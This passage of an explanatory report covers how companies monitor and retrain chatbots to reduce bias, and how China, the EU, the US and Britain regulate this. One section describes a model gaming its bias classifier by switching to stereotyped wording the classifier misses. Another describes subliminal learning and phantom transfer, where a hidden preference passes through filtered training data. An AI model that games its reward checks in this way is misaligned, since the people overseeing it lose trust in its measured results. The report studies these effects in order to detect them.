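The training discourages the original advert and encourages the fair one. But it also encourages "a motherly person", which repeats the stereotype in words the classifier doesn't recognise.

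### When the bias score improves more than the adverts

Suppose that before this training, 60% of the model's nursery adverts ask for a woman, 10% for a motherly person and 30% for someone with experience. Afterwards, the shares are 5%, 45% and 50%. The average bias score falls by more than two-thirds, from 0.59 to about 0.19, but the share of adverts that express the stereotype falls only from 70% to 50%.

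The model has learned to use biased wording that the classifier gives a low bias score, so the classifier can't be used to detect the problem. A different classifier might detect it, unless it learned from the same data and has the same fault. People should therefore read some of the new adverts. Adding a separate reward for following the request also helps, since an advert that said only "Job available" would get a very low bias score.

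Some classifiers would make the model more biased from the start. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a preference for stereotypes in some reward models, and a company that used one of these would reward the bias it wanted to remove.

Corrected answers and preference pairs have a similar weakness if the company takes them only from flagged responses. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses are biased, and the filter catches the 600 with obvious wording but misses the 400 with subtler wording. Even if retraining eliminated the obvious kind, the 400 would remain. The filter would flag none of them, and the company might conclude that the problem was solved.

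A random sample of 2,000 responses would contain about eight of the subtle ones, so reviewers would almost certainly come across the problem. Eight examples are too few to train on, but they could help the team search for others. Active learning would probably miss these responses if their scores were near 0, which is one reason to keep some random selection, as Markov and colleagues did. *Persona Guardrail* applies the same principle to review. When a stronger model checks the filter's decisions, people examine a sample of the cases where the two agree as well as those where they disagree.

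### Traits that survive filtering

Writing thousands of corrected answers by hand is expensive, so a company might have a model write them and use a filter to remove any that are still biased. Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, suggests that filtering may not be enough.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. A student model, identical to the teacher at the start but not given the instruction, trains on the remaining answers. The student can then name the cat as its favourite animal much more often, although that training data never mentions cats.

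The effect depends heavily on the training method. Companies often save money with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 LoRA addition to it has only 64,000. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, while one with all its weights retrained did so 3% of the time.

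In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. When they trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher and tested it with the same system prompt, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves. Without a system prompt in the test, only 12.9% did, not far above the 8.9% before training. The effect was strongest at medium LoRA ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

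Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. When they adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. Retraining all the weights could also transmit the preference, but took far more data. LoRA therefore makes the effect much stronger, but avoiding LoRA doesn't guarantee that the preference won't be transmitted.

A related experiment, called phantom transfer, is closer to what a company would do. A teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for Catholicism or the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. Rules and an AI judge then remove answers that refer to the subject of the preference. Although the judge is told which preference to look for, students trained on the remaining answers still pick it up. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, so at least some of the transfer may come from traces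 the filter missed rather than from an undetectable signal.

None of these experiments tested whether a stereotype about nursery workers would spread this way. The teachers also had instructions to hold a strong preference, whereas a chatbot's bias is usually weaker. But testing the student after training takes little effort, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which found a similar effect in models that also process images, recommends doing so instead of relying on checks of the student's training data.

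### What later training does to bias

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, teaches the model to predict ordinary text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give preferred answers, using, for example, corrected answers, preference pairs and rewards. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes through both stages by testing more than 780 saved versions of various models.

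To measure a model's preference for stereotypes, researchers compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". In the small model OLMo 2 1B, this preference rose mostly in the first 7% of pre-training, as the model learned basic language. It then stayed fairly stable, and post-training changed it only slightly. For stereotypes about professions, the preference rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in a Qwen model but fell by 8.9% in a Llama model.

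The researchers also examined whether post-training had changed how the models represent these stereotypes. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the group, such as "Italy", which disrupted the model's preference for one sentence over the other. They then replaced part of the model's internal state with the same part from an undisturbed run. In the versions from before and after post-training, a state taken from the other version restored the preference about as well as the model's own. Post-training had apparently preserved the underlying representation.

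Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen during pre-training, which would be difficult. In their comparison of models trained on different data, leaving out Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

Yahia and colleagues' conclusion also seems too strong for chatbots. In OpenAI's study of users' names, models showed much less bias after reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, because a model can give a stereotypical sentence a higher probability in a test yet rarely write one for a user. The responses users receive matter most, but a stereotype that remains in the model could reappear in its response to an unusual request. Yahia and colleagues also studied ordinary post-training rather than training aimed at flagged responses, and their internal tests used models with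 at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Post-training can also add bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, before and after post-training. They changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. After post-training, the models were better at selecting applicants whose skills and experience matched the job, but chose older applicants 3.6 percentage points less often on average.

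IBM's Granite 4 became less biased by race during post-training but more biased by age, so a team that checked only race would have judged the training a success. Before post-training, the model chose Black applicants 6.5 points less often than white ones, and afterwards it chose them 1 point more often. Its bias against older applicants rose from zero to 10 points.

The researchers also counted applicants whom at least nine of the ten models rejected more than half the time. Such an applicant could apply to many employers that use different models and hardly ever get an interview.

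| Applicants rejected by nearly all models | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least affected group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most affected group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

The overall rise comes mostly from the models' assessments of qualifications becoming more similar, which is partly what employers want. The gap between the least and most affected groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, mainly because of age. The relative gap narrowed, with the highest rate going from nearly three times the lowest to less than twice. The wider percentage-point gap still means more people lose out because of their group.

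Bone and colleagues suggest that companies could make their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public collections. A more immediate step for a company that retrains on flagged responses is to test the model on groups those responses didn't cover, because a correction for race could come with a new bias about age.

### Does monitoring make models less biased?

If repeated monitoring and retraining works, companies that do it should have less biased models. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They gave 20 models a photo of the supposed user and a request unrelated to the photo, such as writing a story about an imaginary person. They measured how much the answers varied with the user's gender and race, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100.

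In stories, the 16 downloadable models averaged 29.3 and the four proprietary ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 19.0. When the models explained technical terms, the averages were nearly equal, at 4.7 and 4.5. Neither a model's size nor its general ability consistently explained the differences. Safety training did not fully explain them either, because Google's downloadable Gemma 3 had received some and was often more biased than models whose developers reported none. Hirota and colleagues therefore suggest that continuous monitoring and improvement may have reduced bias in the proprietary models.

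The study did not test this hypothesis. The researchers did not measure how much monitoring any company did or what it changed as a result. They acknowledge that training data and methods may also matter, and that they can't separate these effects because companies disclose too little. Four models from two companies are also a very small sample.

The proprietary models were not always better than the downloadable ones. GPT-4o scored 26.3 for gender bias in stories, worse than three of the downloadable models. GPT-5 scored better, at 14.5, which is consistent with steady improvement through monitoring but could equally be due to its different training. OpenAI measures name bias, but its published rates showed no clear progress from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

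A company could test the hypothesis directly by making two copies of a model. It would retrain one on corrections to the biased responses that monitoring had found, and the other on the same amount of ordinary data. If people who didn't know which copy had written each answer judged the first copy's answers to new requests to be better, the company could attribute the difference to the corrections.

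## Rules in China, the European Union, the United States and Britain

A company that finds a biased response can often choose between changing its filter and retraining its model. Some governments limit that choice, and some set tests for a model before launch. The table compares four sets of rules as of December 2026.

| | Before delivery | After delivery | Retraining | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
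| China | Keyword library, test questions, 90% pass rate | Monitoring staff, complaints channel | Correct the model after a fault and reassess it after major updates | Measures binding since August 2023; standard in effect since November 2025 but formally voluntary |
| European Union | Risk management and data checks for high-risk systems | Monitoring plan for high-risk systems | Control of feedback loops | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
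| United States (federal purchases) | Documents from the vendor, and bias-test results if the agency wants them | User reports, government tests | Notice within seven days of a change that materially increases bias | Order and guidance in force; contract clause effective since 19 October 2026 |
| Britain | Filters and tests that depend on the risk level | Live alerts, automatic rollback | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning at the higher levels | Advice only |

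### China's test questions and pass rates

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The Measures require companies that offer generative AI to the public to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health. They must also accept complaints. If they find unlawful content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities.

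The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, lists 31 kinds of risk, including the eight kinds of discriminatory content above and a ninth category for any other discrimination. It also sets minimum sizes for a company's keyword library and test sets, which are shown in the table.

| | Each kind of discrimination | All nine kinds | All risks |
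|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Test questions | 50 | 450 | 2,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 20 | 180 | 500 |

Companies should update the keywords every week and the questions every month. To test a model, they draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand, then run a similar test with software. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

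The standard applies this pass rate to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company can't pass by adding a good output filter to a biased model.

But the pass rate covers all risks together, so a model can pass while doing very badly on discrimination. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 50 on gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5%. A model could fail every question on four kinds of discrimination, about 100 in total, and still reach 90%.

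China's standard is the only one of the four sets of rules that sets a numerical limit on overblocking. Companies need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including ethnicity, gender, age and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample. Because the limit applies to the sample as a whole, a model can meet it while refusing every question on one subject. If 20 of the 500 questions are about health, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, and a model that refused those 12 and answered the rest would have a refusal rate of 4%.

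The standard's main text sets the 90% pass rate, while an appendix gives the keyword and question counts "for reference". The whole standard is formally a recommendation, but according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, such standards become obligations in practice when regulators rely on them in enforcement. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

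### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties that closely match post-delivery monitoring and refinement, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These include software for education, credit assessment, law enforcement and hiring, such as CV-screening tools. General chatbots usually aren't high-risk.

Under Article 15, the developer of a high-risk system that continues to learn after launch must eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if a hiring tool recommends mostly men, recruiters follow its advice, and the tool then learns from the people they hired, its recommendations could become more biased with each round. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that a company retrains and releases again every few months.

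Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written monitoring plan, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.

Companies don't have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments delaying key obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include systems for hiring and credit assessment. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the start date moved to 2 August 2028.

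Some duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, test them adversarially, and report serious incidents. These duties concern large-scale risks, so they probably wouldn't cover a single stereotyped job advert.

In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) argue that even the full Act would do too little after a system's launch to address outputs that favour particular social, cultural or political perspectives. The Act's strongest tools, such as checks on training data, apply before a system goes on sale. Afterwards, the Act relies mainly on providers to monitor themselves through incident reports and periodic audits. Businesses that use the system have a limited role, and users have no direct way to correct it.

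Providers have the logs, which is a practical reason to rely on them. Outsiders could not have run OpenAI's test of users' names on 1.1 million private prompts. But a provider can choose what to publish, as OpenAI does with its name-bias results, so someone independent should be able to check its work.

Kuenzler and Schmid also want more competition between AI companies and more user control over how models work. User control could help with hidden defaults, such as the gender of a doctor in a story. Competition seems less likely to help with stereotypes, because *StereoTales* found that all 23 models it tested shared some associations.

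Privacy law also makes monitoring harder. Kuenzler and Schmid point out that EU rules restrict the use of sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, to detect bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments extended the legal basis for some of this processing, which could make it easier to compare results across groups.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, already requires very large platforms and search engines, including Google Search, to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights. AI Overviews appear inside Google Search, so the warnings about Algerians and Africans could fall under this duty, even though a polite warning is probably not illegal in itself. It is much less certain that the law covers stand-alone chatbots.

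### When a correction counts as bias

In the United States, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, restricts which language models federal agencies can buy. A model must be truthful about facts and neutral, without manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs." OpenAI considered DALL·E 2's pictures of people biased and changed the system to make them more diverse. That change would seem to fit the description, so it could itself count as bias under the order.

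Developers may, however, build in such judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A setting that lets a teacher choose an even split of male and female doctors should therefore be acceptable, while a hidden instruction with the same effect might not be.

The order also includes discrimination by race or sex in DEI. A company could therefore defend a filter that blocks adverts for a woman to work in a nursery, since those adverts discriminate by sex.

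The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out how agencies should apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Vendors must provide a usage policy, a document describing the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, which had to include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

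Agencies can also ask vendors for more information, including which kinds of output their filters restrict and the results of their bias tests. The guidance suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics, a form of counterfactual test. It applies to other kinds of generative AI, such as image generators, only where practicable, although the order's first example of bias was a model, apparently Gemini in 2024, that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

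The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing its own contract clause. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), the March draft named DEI as an ideological dogma. Venable (2026), another law firm, explains that the June draft dropped that reference but still banned developers from intentionally adding "partisan or ideological judgments". The journalist Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version dropped this ban too. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts.

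The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives 19 October 2026 as the clause's effective date, with formal rulemaking to follow. The softer wording doesn't repeal the executive order, and the budget office's guidance remains in force until December 2027 unless its director decides otherwise.

Under the clause, the government can run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. A vendor must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs. But people disagree about what increases bias. For example, a vendor's hidden instruction to vary the race of characters in stories might reduce bias by one measure but increase it by the White House's.

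### For and against the American order

The best argument for the order is that hidden corrections can make a model's output false, as they did in Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers. The order also describes a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. That is unequal treatment by almost any definition, and a counterfactual test would detect it.

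The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* also links the order to supporters' concerns that models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. There is some evidence of a slant, since Kuenzler and Schmid cite research in which most models leaned liberal, though some were conservative on particular issues. The government is acting as a customer, and the order says it should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

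The order's main problem is that it treats some research subjects as ideology. Its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. An employee who asks why equally qualified applicants get different numbers of interviews needs an answer that covers these explanations and the evidence for and against them. A vendor afraid of losing a contract might train its model to avoid these subjects, which would conflict with the order's requirement of truthfulness.

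As with images, the case against corrections is much weaker when the model writes a story than when it answers a factual question, because in a story it has to choose a character's sex somehow.

Others object to how the government applies it. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also objected to the June draft of the contract clause, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

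Requiring vendors to disclose their corrections would resolve some of this disagreement. Both sides could see what a vendor had changed, even if they still disagreed about whether it should have. Vendors can already comply with the order's neutrality principle through disclosure, and they can show the system prompt or test results without revealing the model's weights.

### Britain's four risk levels

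The British government's *LLM Bias*, part of its AI Insights series, is a guide for teams that build or run language models. It sorts systems into four risk levels, and each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Which systems start there | Some of the precautions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal tools | Basic instructions to the model, a bias check before launch |
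| Medium | Systems with external users | Output filter for flagged terms, human review of difficult cases, monthly automated tests |
| High | Public-facing systems, or those that influence decisions about legally protected groups | Counterfactual tests, live bias alerts, fine-tuning |
| Critical | None | Reinforcement learning against bias, user appeals, automatic rollback, monthly external audits |

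A system moves up one level if it deals with age, social class or politics, or if it writes open-ended text. Nearly every chatbot writes open-ended text, so a public one would move from high to critical. GOV.UK Chat would presumably be in the same category as software that helps decide who gets a loan.

The precautions at the critical level include "mandatory human approval decisions". This is sensible if it means that a person must approve decisions such as whether to grant a loan. But no live chatbot could comply if a person had to approve every response, and GOV.UK Chat doesn't work that way.

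Filters can block a suspicious response or flag it for a person to decide. The guidance rates filtering as cheap and moderately effective at reducing bias, with a medium risk of making answers less useful. It rates fine-tuning as more effective but expensive. In support of fine-tuning, it mentions an unnamed study in which as few as 30,000 examples from underrepresented groups significantly reduced bias scores. It gives no evidence for its rating of filtering.

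At the medium level, teams should also calculate a Bias Score, which is the difference between the numbers of male and female terms in a model's output, and a Stereotype Index, which is the "squared sum" of these scores. That phrase is ambiguous. If stories about engineers score +3 and stories about nurses score −3, squaring the scores before adding them gives 18, but adding them before squaring gives 0, which would miss the stereotype.

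### Live alerts and automatic rollback

The British guidance recommends checking a sample of live responses with a fast classifier, even if this means more false alarms, and plotting the results on control charts. Small breaches of the charts' limits lead to an investigation, and large ones lead to immediate action. For critical systems, the software automatically restores the last version the team considered fair, and engineers then look for the cause.

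Automatic rollback acts within minutes, even at night, but a false alarm would cause it to replace a good model. With the usual limits, one daily chart gives a false alarm about once a year, so 20 charts for different groups and tasks would give one every two or three weeks. The guidance says alerts should respond to results that stay outside the limits for a sustained period. If that meant two days in a row, and each day's result were independent, the 20 charts would give a false alarm about once in 19 years. But when the alarm was real, users would get biased responses for another day.

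Rollback also helps only if the new version caused the problem. If a news event prompts thousands of hostile questions about one religion, the old model may do no better. A fault like the one in AI Overviews might not set off the alarm, because a classifier that checks one response at a time would not flag the warnings.

All of this is advice, and the guidance reports no trial of the alerts or the rollback. A team that adopts them could first have the software recommend a rollback without carrying it out, and count how often the engineers agree.

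### Correcting the model

Suppose a user complains that a chatbot keeps writing nursery job adverts that ask for a woman. In China, if the adverts count as unlawful discrimination, the provider has to stop producing them and fix the cause. The Interim Measures mention further training as only one way to do this, so a better filter might be enough. The Standardization Administration of China's standard is stricter, because it says providers should improve the model itself through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or similar methods. Providers also need a process for reassessing the model after an important update.

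The EU AI Act's high-risk duties would cover a hiring tool that learned from recruiters' choices, but not a general chatbot's adverts, even after 2027. American federal rules would matter only if an agency had bought the model, and they focus more on disclosure and contract terms than on retraining. The British guidance recommends recording the incident, its cause and the steps taken to prevent a recurrence. It also suggests using a bias classifier to provide rewards in training, but warns about side effects like those in the previous section, where the model learned to ask for "a motherly person" instead.

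Retraining on real complaints also raises a question of consent, because the examples contain what users typed. The Chinese standard requires companies to record each user's authorisation, and users should be able to reach the opt-out within four clicks. This protects users' privacy, but opt-outs and deleted chats may leave the company with fewer examples of bias on sensitive subjects.

A company that sells one model worldwide may also have to explain to one government a correction it made for another. The Office of Management and Budget lists any changes a vendor made to comply with foreign regulations among the extra details that American agencies can request. A vendor that retrained its model to pass China's discrimination tests might have to tell an American agency, which could then ask whether the new answers were still neutral.
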